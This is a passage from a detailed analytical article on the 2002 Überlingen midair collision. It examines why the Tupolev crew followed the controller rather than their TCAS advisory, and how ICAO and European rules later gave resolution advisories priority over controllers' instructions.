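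The BFU held that crews should not use the TCAS display to make their own assessment of the traffic, and they had no procedure for doing so. But the crew could have questioned the controller without making such an assessment, and this might have drawn his attention back to the upper airspace. According to the BFU, the long wait left the crew uncertain and expecting to manoeuvre. The order to descend relieved that uncertainty, which helps to explain why the instructor acted on it before the controller had finished speaking.

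Switzerland wanted to add the Tupolev's descent through FL 350, the level the controller had cleared it to, as another immediate cause. The Tupolev went through that level at about 1,900 feet per minute and was about 110 feet below it when the aircraft collided. At that rate, it had passed the level only three or four seconds earlier. The BFU agrees that the captain began to level off too late and too gently, and that the instructor did not warn him that they were approaching the level, but it did not make this a separate cause. It assumes that the crew took the instruction more as an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision than as an ordinary change of level.

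### Traffic at "2 o'clock"

After the instructor acknowledged the second order, the controller told the crew that they had traffic "at your 2 o'clock position now at 3-6-0". In clock directions, 12 o'clock is straight ahead, so he was telling them to look right. The Boeing was on their left, at 10 o'clock according to the BFU and 39 degrees left of the Tupolev's nose according to the TCAS data. The BFU suggests that the controller may have given the mirror image of the true position, but does not rule out other explanations.

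The instructor searched ahead and to the right but saw nothing. Nine seconds before the collision he asked where the traffic was, and the copilot answered, "Here, on the left." The BFU believes the wrong direction added to the crew's confusion.

The altitude given, FL 360, was also wrong. The Boeing had already descended to about FL 356, but the controller's screen still showed FL 359, too close to its assigned level to suggest a descent. This error may have done more harm than the wrong direction, because a descending crew who hear that the traffic is at FL 360 will conclude that it is above them and that they should keep descending.

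In its dissent, Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the RA because they were by then at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them that the traffic was above, at FL 360. That may explain why they did not change their minds later, but it cannot explain their original decision. The RA came while the Tupolev was still at 36,000 feet, and the controller gave the traffic's level about 17 seconds later. His first order had mentioned crossing traffic without giving its level or direction.

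### The Boeing crew's response

The Boeing's commander switched off the autopilot and started down about two seconds after the RA, well within the five seconds allowed. He pushed more gently than the designers had assumed, changing the vertical load by about 0.1 g instead of 0.25 g, so the aircraft took about 12 seconds from the RA to reach 1,500 feet per minute. The FAA expects pilots to reach that rate within five seconds, and the commander would be slow by that standard. The airline's manual required him to begin immediately but set no time for reaching the rate. The BFU judged his response correct, and he also responded promptly to the TCAS instruction to descend faster.

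At first the captain was doing both pilots' jobs. Normally one pilot flies an RA while the other watches for the traffic, monitors the manoeuvre and talks to the controller. The copilot had come back as soon as he heard the TA. At 21:35:05, before he was seated, he said, "Traffic right there," and by 21:35:10 he was in his seat with his headset on.

The Boeing's pilots reported to Zurich 23 seconds after the RA. The BFU considers that delay too long in general, but accepts that they called at the first opportunity. The frequency was free for about six seconds after the RA, but the commander was alone then and beginning to fly the manoeuvre by hand. The controller then repeated his order to the Tupolev, its instructor acknowledged it, and the controller gave the traffic information. The Boeing's pilots called as soon as the frequency cleared. Both used the call sign "Dilmun six hundred", which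 they regularly used on the leg from Brussels to Bahrain, instead of "Dilmun six one one". The BFU attributes the mistake to stress.

The controller missed the Boeing's report, which was garbled and coincided with the Airbus's call. The Tupolev's crew were listening on the same frequency, but none of them reacted either. The BFU thinks that they could not make out the words or were under too much stress to understand them. The report, made 13 seconds before the collision, was the only direct statement they could have received that the Boeing was descending.

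Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller tell the Tupolev to descend, and so had a real chance to avoid the collision. Russia counted three such orders, but the transcript contains two, followed by the traffic information. Only the commander could have heard the first order and most of what followed, because the copilot was away from his headset. The RA sounded during the last second of the first order and required the commander's full attention. The BFU considers it likely that he did not work out what the order meant for him. That seems a fair judgement, because he had to fly the manoeuvre alone and had no reason to expect the other crew to do the opposite of their own advisory.

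### What the crews had practised

The Tupolev's crew had received many more hours of formal TCAS training than the Boeing's. The Russian programme set aside 40 hours for theory and eight for practical instruction, at state centres whose teachers the American manufacturers had trained. The Boeing pilots' classroom course took part of a day and included a video.

The Boeing's pilots had better practical training than the Tupolev's crew. They had learned in a simulator to respond to RAs immediately and to divide the work between them, and the commander had practised this again on 24 and 25 June, a week before the accident. The Tupolev's crew did their practical training in a parked aircraft, where they could learn the controls and displays but could not practise a manoeuvre. European guidance on TCAS training called theory and simulator practice "complementary and indivisible parts". According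 to the BFU, simulator training is meant mainly to teach pilots to choose the right response under stress, and secondarily to fly it accurately.

The Tupolev's pilots had also had little chance to learn to use TCAS on the job. In the first half of 2002, the captain had made 12 flights outside Russia in aircraft with TCAS, and the instructor had made four. The TCAS computer had stored one other event that evening, a TA just after take-off from Moscow that did not lead to an RA.

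Simulator training probably explains much of the Boeing commander's speed in following TCAS, but it does not fully explain why his crew obeyed the system and the Tupolev's did not. The Boeing crew's simulator exercises did not include an RA that conflicted with a controller's instruction, which the BFU says was typical of the industry. The commander did not face such a conflict on 1 July either. The controller gave him no instruction to climb or stay level after the RA, so following TCAS meant leaving his assigned level but not disobeying an urgent order. Only the Tupolev's crew had to choose between opposite instructions given at the same moment, and neither crew had trained for that.

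After the accident, the BFU recommended that Russia use simulators or interactive computer training to teach TCAS manoeuvres. It also wanted crew resource management courses to include TCAS encounters, which would give crews practice in discussing an RA as well as flying it.

### Why seeing the other aircraft did not help

The Tupolev's captain saw the Boeing's lights 56 seconds before the collision, when the two aircraft were about 20 kilometres apart. He could not tell from the lights whether the aircraft would collide or how to prevent it.

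An aircraft's apparent size depends on its real size and its distance:

apparent size = real size ÷ (closing speed × time left)

The BFU used the mean closing speed of 365 metres a second to calculate the Boeing's apparent size in milliradians. An object one metre wide and one kilometre away measures one milliradian. The Boeing measured about 1.5 when the captain first saw it and only 2.3 at the RA, 20 seconds later. Eight seconds before the collision it measured 10.4, and by the same formula it would have measured about 80 with one second left. The apparent size doubles each time the remaining time halves, so nearly all the visible growth comes at the end. In the dark the pilots would at first have seen lights rather than the outline of an aircraft, which made the early changes even harder to detect.

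Movement across the windscreen gave the Tupolev's crew little help either, because two aircraft on a steady collision course each stay at the same angle from the other. Over the last minute the Boeing remained roughly 30 to 45 degrees left of the Tupolev's nose, and some of the variation came from the Tupolev's own slight turns to the right. Pilots naturally sense danger when something grows quickly or rushes towards them, so a light that hardly moves can seem harmless. From the colour of the Boeing's position lights, the crew could have worked out that its right wing faced them and roughly which way it was heading, but not whether it was climbing or descending.

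Height was the hardest thing to judge and the most important, because both the controller and TCAS were using height to keep the aircraft apart. With no horizon or ground lights for comparison, the captain could read the height difference only from his TCAS display. Even after the Boeing's copilot saw the Tupolev, neither he nor the commander could tell that it was descending too. The right-of-way rules, which tell pilots who must give way when two aircraft converge, were of no practical use because pilots can apply them only if they can see how the other aircraft is moving.

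Both crews recognised the danger in the final seconds, David Learmount reported in *Flight International*, based on the BFU's early findings. The Boeing's copilot called "descend" six seconds before the collision and "descend hard" four seconds later, and the commander pushed the column fully forward. In the last second the Tupolev's captain pulled his column back abruptly as the throttles went to full power. The pilots were now steering the Boeing down and the Tupolev up, as TCAS had first advised 36 seconds earlier, but neither aircraft had time to respond. The Tupolev was still descending when the Boeing's tail fin struck its left wing and fuselage, and it broke up in the air. The Boeing lost about 80 percent of its fin, went out of control and crashed in a forest about 7 kilometres away.

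## The case for obeying the controller

The only reason the Tupolev's instructor gave for ignoring the advisory to climb was that the controller was guiding the aircraft down. He had no time to say more, but in 2002 a pilot could have made some good arguments for the same choice.

A controller sees more traffic than TCAS, which detects only aircraft with working transponders, and has more ways of resolving a conflict. TCAS can only send aircraft up or down, while a controller can also turn them, choose which one to move, and check that the new level is empty. Within two months of the collision, Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld who analyses the safety of complex systems, described a clearance as a commitment by air traffic control to keep a piece of airspace free for one aircraft (*Technical Note RVS-Occ-02-02*, 2002). A crew that follows an RA leaves that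 airspace for airspace that nobody is keeping clear. In busy areas there may be other aircraft 1,000 feet above and below, and crews following RAs were departing from their assigned levels by about 650 feet on average, enough to set off more alerts. Ladkin cites an incident over Switzerland in September 2000, when a series of needless advisories ended with two aircraft flying head-on, 400 feet apart vertically and 2.9 NM apart horizontally.

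He also doubted that TCAS could always handle three aircraft. With two at the same level, TCAS sends one up and the other down, so their paths cannot cross. A third aircraft must share a direction with one of the others. Ladkin worked through several arrangements and found that later advisories could resolve most of them. In the one he could not resolve, TCAS has sent aircraft A down and aircraft B up when aircraft C descends towards B from above. If TCAS then tells B to climb faster and C to descend faster, so that they cross, C heads towards A. A and C may already be too close for a normal advisory to separate them. A controller who noticed in time could turn one of them away.

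The controller was also responsible for keeping aircraft separated, and TCAS did not reduce that responsibility. ICAO's Annex 11, on air traffic services, directed states to disregard TCAS when deciding whether an area needed air traffic control. PANS-ATM, ICAO's procedures for controllers, required them to give aircraft with TCAS the same service as aircraft without it. The BFU notes that an airliner carried only one TCAS computer and could fly for up to ten days with it out of order. Pilots could reasonably regard such a device as a supplement to the controller, and its manufacturer called it a "backup".

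The controller's order would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. The Boeing had been cruising at about 36,005 feet and the aircraft collided at 34,890, so the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet beneath it. *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System* (Ladkin, 2004) gives a lower figure of about 600 feet and formally proves that the use of TCAS was a necessary cause of the collision. The Boeing descended only because of a TCAS instruction, and without that descent the aircraft would not have collided. The proof is sound, but it cannot show which instruction should have prevailed. By the same reasoning, the controller's order was also a necessary cause if the BFU is right that the Tupolev's crew would otherwise have climbed.

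### The rules in force on 1 July 2002

ICAO's rules gave pilots little help with that choice. Annex 2, the Rules of the Air, mentioned RAs only in connection with right of way. A pilot in command who had right of way still had to take whatever action would best avert a collision, including a manoeuvre based on an RA. An RA could therefore override right of way, but the annex did not rank RAs against controllers' orders.

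PANS-OPS, ICAO's procedures for flight crews, said that TCAS indications were meant to "assist" pilots. Its instructions on RAs were not to prevent pilots in command from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. It implied that crews could deviate from a controller's instruction in order to follow an RA, since it told them to report the deviation and return to the instruction promptly afterwards. But it did not require them to follow the RA, and it did not cover an RA and a controller's order arriving together. The BFU thought it gave pilots a freedom that was incompatible with TCAS.

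ICAO's clearest warning against manoeuvring opposite to an RA was in Attachment A to Annex 10, guidance material in a largely technical volume that few pilots would read. It said that such manoeuvres could reduce separation and "must be avoided", particularly when both aircraft had TCAS. In August 1997, ICAO sent its members a State Letter on how to train crews to respond in the right direction within five seconds. The BFU found this letter much clearer than Annex 2 and PANS-OPS, but partly at odds with them.

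The manufacturer's guide, published in English and Russian, called TCAS a backup to air traffic control and to pilots' own lookout. But its chapter on pilots' responsibilities said that if an RA was inconsistent with a clearance, the pilot had to follow the RA without delay unless he invoked emergency authority. FlightGlobal counted the guide among the texts that put controllers' instructions above an RA, which fits the word "backup" but not the detailed instructions. According to the BFU, the guide failed to explain that keeping aircraft separated and preventing a collision at the last moment are different jobs. A backup for separation might have to wait until the controller had stopped giving instructions, whereas TCAS had to act even if he was still giving them.

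Because the aircraft were over Germany, German rules applied to both crews. Paragraph 13 of the Air Traffic Order repeated the idea in Annex 2 and called RAs "recommendations". The BFU found that the paragraph could mean either that an RA overrode right of way or that pilots could depart from both. Germany's Aeronautical Information Publication (AIP), the official handbook for flying there, was more specific. Pilots should follow every RA unless they could see the other aircraft and decide that they did not need to change their flight path. Even then, they should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because TCAS might be coordinating with the other aircraft without their knowledge. The BFU considered the AIP out of date and not clear enough, but its instruction never to manoeuvre against an RA was clear.

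The Tupolev's flight manual contains the best evidence both for and against the instructor's view. One section, dated December 1999, called the crew's lookout and the correct execution of all controllers' instructions the most important means of avoiding collisions. It described TCAS as an "additional instrument". A table from March 2001 listed the response to a climb advisory under the heading "recommendation to the crew". But a list of warnings in the same chapter prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an RA. The original Russian, which the BFU prints, is more direct than the English translation. It literally forbids crews to carry out commands opposite to those the system gives, which would include a controller's order to descend when the system commands a climb. The list also ranked the ground proximity warning, which alerts crews to terrain, above an RA, but it did not say where a controller's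 order ranked.

Two Western texts favoured the RA more clearly. An October 1998 leaflet from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of European regulators, said pilots should follow the RA if a controller gave a conflicting instruction at the same time. An FAA circular of October 2001 told pilots to respond to an RA immediately unless doing so would endanger the flight or they could see the other aircraft well enough to be sure of avoiding it. Neither text had legal force for these crews, although the Boeing's operator based its training on the FAA circular.

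| Text | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew | Position on an order that contradicts an RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO Annex 2 and PANS-OPS | Applied through national rules | Applied through national rules | Left to the pilot |
| ICAO Annex 10, Attachment A | Guidance | Guidance | Do not manoeuvre against the RA |
| ICAO State Letter | Training guidance, not fully carried out | Training guidance, met by following the FAA circular | Respond to the RA within five seconds |
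| Manufacturer's guide | Basis for manual and training | Basis for manual and training | Follow the RA, although TCAS is a "backup" |
| German Air Traffic Order | Law | Law | Unclear |
| German AIP | Official guidance | Official guidance | Do not manoeuvre against the RA |
| JAA leaflet | No legal force | No legal force | Follow the RA |
| FAA circular | No legal force | No legal force, but used in training | Follow the RA, with exceptions |
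| Tupolev flight manual | Binding | Did not apply | Controller first, but no manoeuvre against the RA |
| Boeing operator's manual | Did not apply | Binding | Do not manoeuvre against the RA |

The Tupolev's crew therefore had some written support for declining to climb, but very little for descending. Every text that specifically discussed manoeuvring against an RA, including the crew's own manual, advised against it or prohibited it. The manual also required the crew to carry out controllers' instructions correctly, so they could not fully comply with it once the controller's instruction conflicted with the RA. If they had stayed level, they would have disobeyed the controller without manoeuvring against the RA, and they would have avoided the collision. The Boeing, descending at the rate its first advisory called for, would have passed about 700 feet below them. Few crews could have worked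 this out in the seconds available, especially after starting to descend.

### Ladkin's third aircraft

Ladkin offers a more ambitious defence of the descent, based on the controller's mistaken report of traffic at "2 o'clock". He proposed it in 2002, before the cockpit transcripts were public, and developed it in his 2004 paper. He does not claim that the crew actually reasoned this way. He asks what a perfectly rational commander could have concluded from everything the crew had been told and could see:

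1. The crew can see the Boeing to their left, both on the TCAS display and through the window.
2. The controller reports traffic to their right at FL 360. They see nothing there, so it may be a second aircraft that TCAS has not detected.
3. The controller apparently knows where this aircraft is and wants the Tupolev to descend, so it is probably at FL 360 or above. Climbing could bring the Tupolev closer to it.
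4. The RA to climb takes account only of the Boeing, because TCAS cannot avoid an aircraft it has not detected.
5. The crew have some chance of avoiding the aircraft they can see and none of avoiding the one they cannot, so they should descend.

Ladkin argues that descending was the only choice consistent with all the procedures the crew had to follow. The German AIP let pilots who could see the traffic decline an RA, and the Tupolev's manual put controllers first. He adds that Russian habits may also have favored descending. Russia had published a different rule in its own AIP for aircraft converging at the same level, under which a pilot with traffic on the left descends and a pilot with traffic on the right climbs. Under that rule, the Tupolev would have descended and the Boeing would have climbed, the reverse of their RAs, but the rule did not apply in Germany.

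The procedures do not support Ladkin's claim about them. The AIP allowed a pilot who saw the traffic to stay on the current flight path, but not to manoeuvre against the RA. Ladkin quotes the section of the Tupolev's manual that gave controllers priority but leaves out its ban on opposing an RA. In his conclusions, he accepts that the procedures prohibited manoeuvring against an RA.

The timing also counts against Ladkin's argument and Russia's similar defence of the crew. Ladkin places the controller's incorrect traffic report with the second order, seven seconds after the RA. The timeline in the appendices to the BFU report places the traffic report after the crew had acknowledged that order, and the transcript shows it beginning at about 21:35:12, when the Tupolev had already been descending for about 15 seconds.

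Ladkin wrote on his web page about the accident, *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, that the BFU's final report confirmed his conjecture about what the crew might have thought. The recorded conversation offers little support for that conjecture. In the transcript of the last minute, nobody in the Tupolev mentions a second aircraft. When the instructor asked where "it" was, the copilot directed him to the left, so the copilot at least seems to have taken the controller to mean the Boeing.

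The fifth step is the weakest part of the reasoning, because the crew could not judge the Boeing's height from its lights and so had no reliable way to avoid it by eye. The second step is more plausible than it may seem. An undetected airliner was unlikely because aircraft at that height had to carry transponders, but the Tupolev's manual warned that TCAS could not detect an aircraft whose transponder was off or set to a particular Russian mode.

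The argument is more useful as a warning about future encounters than as an explanation of this one. A controller may order a crew to descend because of traffic the crew cannot identify, at the same moment that TCAS issues an RA to climb. The crew cannot tell whether the controller and TCAS are reacting to the same aircraft. If they are not, following the RA could put the crew in the path of the aircraft the controller wants them to avoid. Ladkin concluded that it was premature to make pilots follow every RA, as the BFU recommended, before someone had established which encounters TCAS could not resolve.

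### What the other states argued

Russia came closest to an official defence of the Tupolev's crew. Russia, Bahrain and Switzerland submitted statements disagreeing with parts of the BFU's report. The BFU printed the statements in its appendices without replying to them. The United States, which also took part in the investigation, only pointed out editorial mistakes.

Russia proposed its own wording for the causes. It blamed air traffic control for tolerating the approaching loss of separation and added that the controller had given the Boeing no instructions. It said the false traffic direction and the contradictory instructions had not helped the Tupolev's crew make the right decision. Yet it kept the BFU's statement that the crew's manoeuvre went against the RA, and it referred to a "correct decision" that they had not reached. It defended the crew by saying they had been unable to follow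 the RA, but it did not argue that a controller's order ranked higher.

Switzerland, whose controller had given the order, asked for a finding that favoured TCAS. According to its statement, simulation showed that the original RAs would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's order could also have prevented the collision, but only if the Boeing had stayed level.

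Bahrain mostly wanted harsher criticism of Skyguide's management. It feared that some findings would make individuals look at fault for failing to cope with a situation the system had not prepared them for. It asked why managers had not carried out even a simple risk assessment or kept two controllers working that night. It also questioned the description of the traffic as light when three aircraft had required so much attention. These criticisms matter to the case for obeying the controller, which assumes that the controller is free to watch the traffic.

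### What the controller did not know

When the Zurich controller repeated his order at 21:35:03, both crews had received their RAs seven seconds earlier, but he did not know about them. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, compared with every second for TCAS, and did not clearly show the Boeing descending until 28 seconds after the RAs, eight seconds before the collision. He could see more aircraft than either TCAS computer, but his information about these two was older and less complete.

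PANS-ATM relied on the crew to tell the controller about an RA. Once a pilot reported one, the controller was not to try to change that aircraft's flight path, although he could still pass on traffic information. The Boeing's crew could not report theirs until 23 seconds after it sounded. Ladkin points out that for those 23 seconds the controller had a false view of the situation and could still influence what happened. During that time, the controller repeated his order and gave a wrong traffic report.

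The legal argument for obeying the controller was also weaker than it looked. Under PANS-ATM, as soon as an aircraft left its clearance to follow an RA, the controller stopped being responsible for separating it from any other aircraft that its manoeuvre directly affected. The Boeing began its RA descent a few seconds before the controller repeated his order to the Tupolev to descend. By the wording of the procedure, although he had no way of knowing it, he was by then no longer responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart.

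"Obey the controller" is also hard to turn into a rule that would have worked that night. If the rule applies only when a controller gives a crew an urgent order, the Tupolev descends as ordered and the Boeing, which has received no such order, follows its RA and descends too, which is what happened. If the rule also covers existing clearances, the Boeing stays at FL 360 and the collision does not occur. But aircraft under air traffic control almost always have an assigned level or a clearance to change it, so crews could rarely follow an RA, and TCAS would be of little use when a controller had made a mistake or missed a conflict.

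Better information would have helped the controller, and Ladkin suggested sending RAs to controllers automatically. Even an instant message would have come too late to stop the first order, which ended in the same second the RAs began. But it could have stopped him from repeating the order seven seconds later, and it might have given him time to withdraw the order and let the crew follow TCAS.

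## The case for always following the advisory

Only the Tupolev's crew had received both instructions, so only they could choose between them. The BFU concluded that pilots in that situation needed one fixed procedure, which was to comply with the RA without delay and then tell the controller. A crew can follow this procedure without knowing what the controller can see or whether he has also given the other crew an order.

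### Why the RA should come first

The BFU argued that TCAS issues an RA only when other means of preventing a collision, such as a controller's separation, are failing or wrong. The controller's latest order may then be part of the problem. This overstates the case a little, because TCAS may issue an RA while the controller's separation is still intact. The FAA's current guidance for crews, *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), acknowledges this but advises them to follow such RAs anyway, because they may be unable to judge at the time whether the threat is real. This argument is stronger than the BFU's. If crews were allowed to ignore needless RAs, they would have to decide which ones were needless, and a crew who trusted their controller could easily mistake a necessary RA for a needless one.

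Checking with the controller also takes time. The BFU thought that consulting him after an RA, or trying to clarify the situation with other instruments, would defeat the purpose of TCAS. A crew that spent 15 seconds questioning an order and listening to the answer would lose 375 feet of climb or descent at the standard RA rate, and the controller might still be looking at a radar picture from before the RA.

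The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but said that a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". The way TCAS chose the directions over Lake Constance supports this. The Boeing was lower than the Tupolev by one or two of the 25-foot steps in which the aircraft reported their altitudes. TCAS avoids making aircraft cross each other's level where it can, so it sent the Boeing down and the Tupolev up. Neither crew could have seen so small a difference in the dark. The controller told the Tupolev to descend, which fitted the later descent to FL 350 shown on its control strip at Zurich. He and TCAS chose independently, so whether they agreed was a matter of luck.

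A crew's response also affects the other aircraft. According to training objectives in ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter to its member states, a crew who do not respond to an RA lose the protection of their own TCAS. If the other aircraft has TCAS too, they also restrict the manoeuvres its computer can select, and leave it less well protected than if their own aircraft had carried no TCAS at all. A TCAS computer can select the better direction against an aircraft without TCAS, but against one with TCAS it must coordinate its selection with the other computer, which is designed on the assumption that its own crew will comply. Requiring airlines to carry TCAS without requiring their crews to follow it can therefore put other people at greater risk. For this reason the BFU held that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide comply with it.

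Some pilots had asked for such a rule long before the accident. According to the FAA, a representative of the Air Line Pilots Association, the American pilots' union, told a congressional hearing in October 1992 that TCAS should be a last resort to which pilots respond "in a mandatory sense". The representative still wanted controllers to be responsible for separation, which is compatible with mandatory compliance because an RA takes priority only until the conflict is over.

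Ladkin's objection remains that a crew following an RA may fly into airspace that nobody is keeping clear. The FAA replies that TCAS tracks all nearby aircraft with working transponders, so its advice takes them into account. This only partly answers him, because his unresolved encounter involved three aircraft that TCAS could detect. The rule can still limit how long and how far vertically a crew depart from their clearance, and ICAO's version is meant to do so.

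### Four possible outcomes

A simplified calculation shows what would have happened if the crews had made different choices. It assumes that the aircraft are at the same level 36 seconds before their paths cross, when both RAs sound. A crew following an RA take five seconds to react and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second:

(36 − 5) seconds × 25 feet per second = 775 feet

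The figure for the Tupolev's descent on the controller's order comes from the actual flight, in which it lost about 1,100 feet.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Vertical distance at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its RA and climbs | Follows its RA and descends | About 1,550 feet |
| Stays level | Follows its RA and descends | About 775 feet |
| Follows the controller and descends | Stays level | About 1,100 feet |
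| Follows the controller and descends | Follows its RA and descends | None: collision |

The calculation ignores the small initial difference in height and any later advisories. With both crews complying, TCAS might have issued advisories to level off before the aircraft were 1,550 feet apart. The calculation also ignores the time an aircraft needs to reach the required rate, which would reduce the height change from each RA manoeuvre by about 40 feet. The first case has better support than this arithmetic, because the BFU reports that EUROCONTROL's TCAS specialists ran three simulations and also found safe separation.

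The table does not show that the controller's order was safer than a single RA. The 1,100 feet reflects a prompt descent that reached more than 2,000 feet per minute. At the normal 1,000 feet per minute, the Tupolev would have passed less than 600 feet below the Boeing.

The crews could have avoided the collision if both had given priority to the controller or both had given priority to TCAS. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Even good advice can fail if the other crew is following a different source, so crews need both good advice and a shared rule about which source to follow, much as drivers need to agree on which side of the road to use.

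The need for a shared rule does not by itself explain why TCAS should come first. The case for TCAS is that it instructs both crews. It gave them compatible instructions in the same second, while the controller gave an order only to the Tupolev. If the rule had been to follow the controller, the Boeing's crew would have had to ignore their RA and stay level. Under a rule that puts the RA first, each crew only has to follow its own equipment.

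The second and fourth rows show that a crew who stay level halve the vertical distance but still leave room to pass, whereas a crew who manoeuvre against their RA can remove the distance altogether. The ban on opposing an RA is therefore more important than the duty to follow it, but a good rule needs both. The ban must also cover a crew who are already climbing or descending the wrong way when the RA sounds, because they can oppose it by carrying on. The Tupolev's captain was in almost that position.

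### How ICAO changed the rule

An earlier near miss over Japan prompted ICAO's first response, which came within two months of the Überlingen collision. In January 2001 a crew there had followed a controller's order against an RA, and their airliner narrowly missed another. Japan published its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision. On 30 August ICAO wrote to its member states about the Japanese case and noted that Germany was investigating another. It asked them to check urgently that national documents and airline manuals required crews to follow RAs, and never to manoeuvre against them, even if a controller gave conflicting instructions. It also wanted pilots to show in their regular proficiency checks that they could respond correctly to RAs.

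The 2002 letter reprinted training objectives from 1997, which already called for pilots to follow the RA if a contradictory order arrived at the same time. The RA's priority was therefore not new in 2002, but ICAO had put it in training guidance and not in its operating procedures for pilots. The BFU confuses the two letters, citing the reference number of the 2002 letter with the date of the 1997 one.

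On 1 October 2002, well before it finished its investigation, the BFU recommended that ICAO change Annex 2, PANS-OPS and Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft. The changes would require pilots to obey an RA whether a contrary order came "prior to, during, or after" it, unless it was too dangerous to comply. The word "prior" mattered because the controller had begun his order to the Tupolev before the RA, and a rule that covered only simultaneous instructions would have left that case open to dispute.

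ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), a paper its secretariat prepared for a conference that autumn, reports that member states widely supported the proposed changes when ICAO consulted them. On 13 March 2003 the ICAO Council adopted an amendment to Annex 6, applicable from 27 November, that required airlines to include instructions and training requirements for TCAS in their operations manuals. The amendment did not establish whether an RA takes priority over a controller's order. ICAO put that rule in PANS-OPS, in a change the Council also approved for application in 2003.

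The new text, in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, requires pilots to respond immediately and "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. It also requires them to "not manoeuvre in the opposite sense to an RA". According to a note, failing to manoeuvre can be just as dangerous if it leaves the aircraft climbing or descending the wrong way. Pilots must keep the change of flight path to the minimum the RA requires and return promptly to their clearance afterwards, which limits their time in airspace that nobody has cleared for them.

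ICAO also made the wording of the procedures firmer. They had described TCAS indications as "intended to assist" pilots, and now say pilots "shall" use them to avoid collisions. But ICAO kept the sentence about pilots' "best judgement and full authority", along with an exception for cases in which following the RA would endanger the aircraft. EUROCONTROL (2003) nevertheless told crews in an October bulletin that the amendment clearly instructed them to follow the RA.

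In its final recommendations of May 2004, the BFU also asked ICAO to make the rules consistent across its annexes, procedures and guidance, and to forbid pilots to manoeuvre against an RA or to "maintain a vertical rate in the opposite sense". It recommended that the FAA have the manufacturer rewrite the TCAS manual, which had called the system a "backup". It also wanted ICAO to use its audits to check that all TCAS users respond consistently. This request follows from the argument about coordination, because a crew can rely on the rule only if crews from other countries follow it too.

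### The rule now in force

ICAO's procedures for pilots are now in Volume III of PANS-OPS, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*. In a more recent regional safety advisory, ICAO still calls for an immediate response unless it would endanger the aircraft, and accepts that pilots "will at times manoeuvre contrary to ATC instructions".

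In 2011, the European Commission introduced common operating procedures for the EU with *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011*. An earlier rule for European airlines, which *ACAS Regulation and Procedures* reproduces, had required pilots to follow an RA even against "the vertical element" of a controller's instruction. The conflict is limited to that element because TCAS II never advises a turn. A crew told to turn and descend can often make the turn while following an RA to climb. For certain approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, the FAA likewise advises crews to follow TCAS vertically and still make the controller's turn if the controller breaks off the approach.

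The current European rule is SERA.11014, part of the Standardised European Rules of the Air. The United Kingdom has kept it, and the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* gives the text. The rule's main instructions to pilots are almost identical to ICAO's 2003 wording. The FAA's guidance of 20 November 2024 gives RAs the same priority, but it is not legally binding and assigns the controller a slightly different role.

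| Question | EU rule, SERA.11014 | FAA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What if an RA conflicts with a controller's instruction? | Pilots must "follow the RA" | RAs "take precedence over any ATC instructions" |
| May a crew manoeuvre against an RA? | No | Not on the basis of a controller's instruction alone |
| What must the controller do after a crew report an RA? | Not try to change the aircraft's flight path until they report "clear of conflict" | Not give instructions that contradict the RA |
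| When does the controller stop being responsible for separation from affected aircraft? | When the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the RA, or when the pilot reports an RA | When the crew have reported the RA and begun the manoeuvre |

Under the European rule, the controller becomes responsible again when he acknowledges the crew's report that they have resumed their clearance. If they are still returning to it, he can give them a new clearance instead, and he becomes responsible again when they acknowledge it.

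A controller's duty not to interfere still depends on a crew reporting the RA. Under either text, the Zurich controller could have repeated his order seven seconds after the RAs without breaking the rule, because neither crew had told him about them. SERA.11014 would, however, have required the Tupolev's instructor to follow the RA despite both of the controller's orders, unless doing so would have endangered the aircraft. The copilot could have cited an explicit rule when he pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb.

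Crews are also required to report less detail now. In 2003 ICAO wanted them to tell the controller the direction of any deviation from their clearance. SERA.11014 does not require them to give the direction, and the FAA recommends saying only "TCAS RA", whereas the Boeing's crew said "TCAS descent". From a clear report in today's wording, the controller would have known to stop intervening, but the Tupolev's crew would not have learned that the Boeing was descending. That information matters less under the precedence rule, because a crew following their own RA do not need to work out what the other aircraft is doing.

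## The case for leaving the last word to the pilot

A pilot who must follow an RA whatever the controller says is still the pilot in command. The European regulation that contains the precedence rule also has a general clause on avoiding collisions, reproduced in the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*. Under that clause, nothing in the regulation relieves the pilot in command of the duty to take whatever action "will best avert collision", including manoeuvres based on RAs. The FAA tells crews that TCAS does not reduce their authority or their responsibility for a safe flight. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, describes the equipment as a means of assisting pilots with advice.

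These texts reflect the view that no pilot should have to obey a device in every situation. TCAS relies on transponder replies and a few measurements from its own aircraft, and its designers could not foresee every situation in which a climb or descent would be dangerous. The pilot is responsible for the flight and should therefore be able to refuse an instruction from TCAS. Otherwise, a crew might have to fly into a hillside to avoid another aircraft.

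This does not make an RA optional in the ordinary sense, because pilots have only five seconds to respond, which leaves no time to deliberate. The BFU accepted the pilot's final authority in principle, but replied that the pilot has no better basis for the decision than TCAS provides. That reply suggests that refusing an RA can be right when the crew have evidence of a danger TCAS does not measure, but is much harder to justify when they are only second-guessing the other aircraft's height and path, which TCAS measures better than they can.

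### When following the advisory would endanger the aircraft

The European rule lets pilots decline an RA if following it would "jeopardise the safety of the aircraft", but does not list the dangers that qualify. The FAA names three warnings that come before an RA:

- a stall warning, which means that the wings are close to losing their lift
- a windshear warning, which means that a sudden change of wind may rob the aircraft of speed or height
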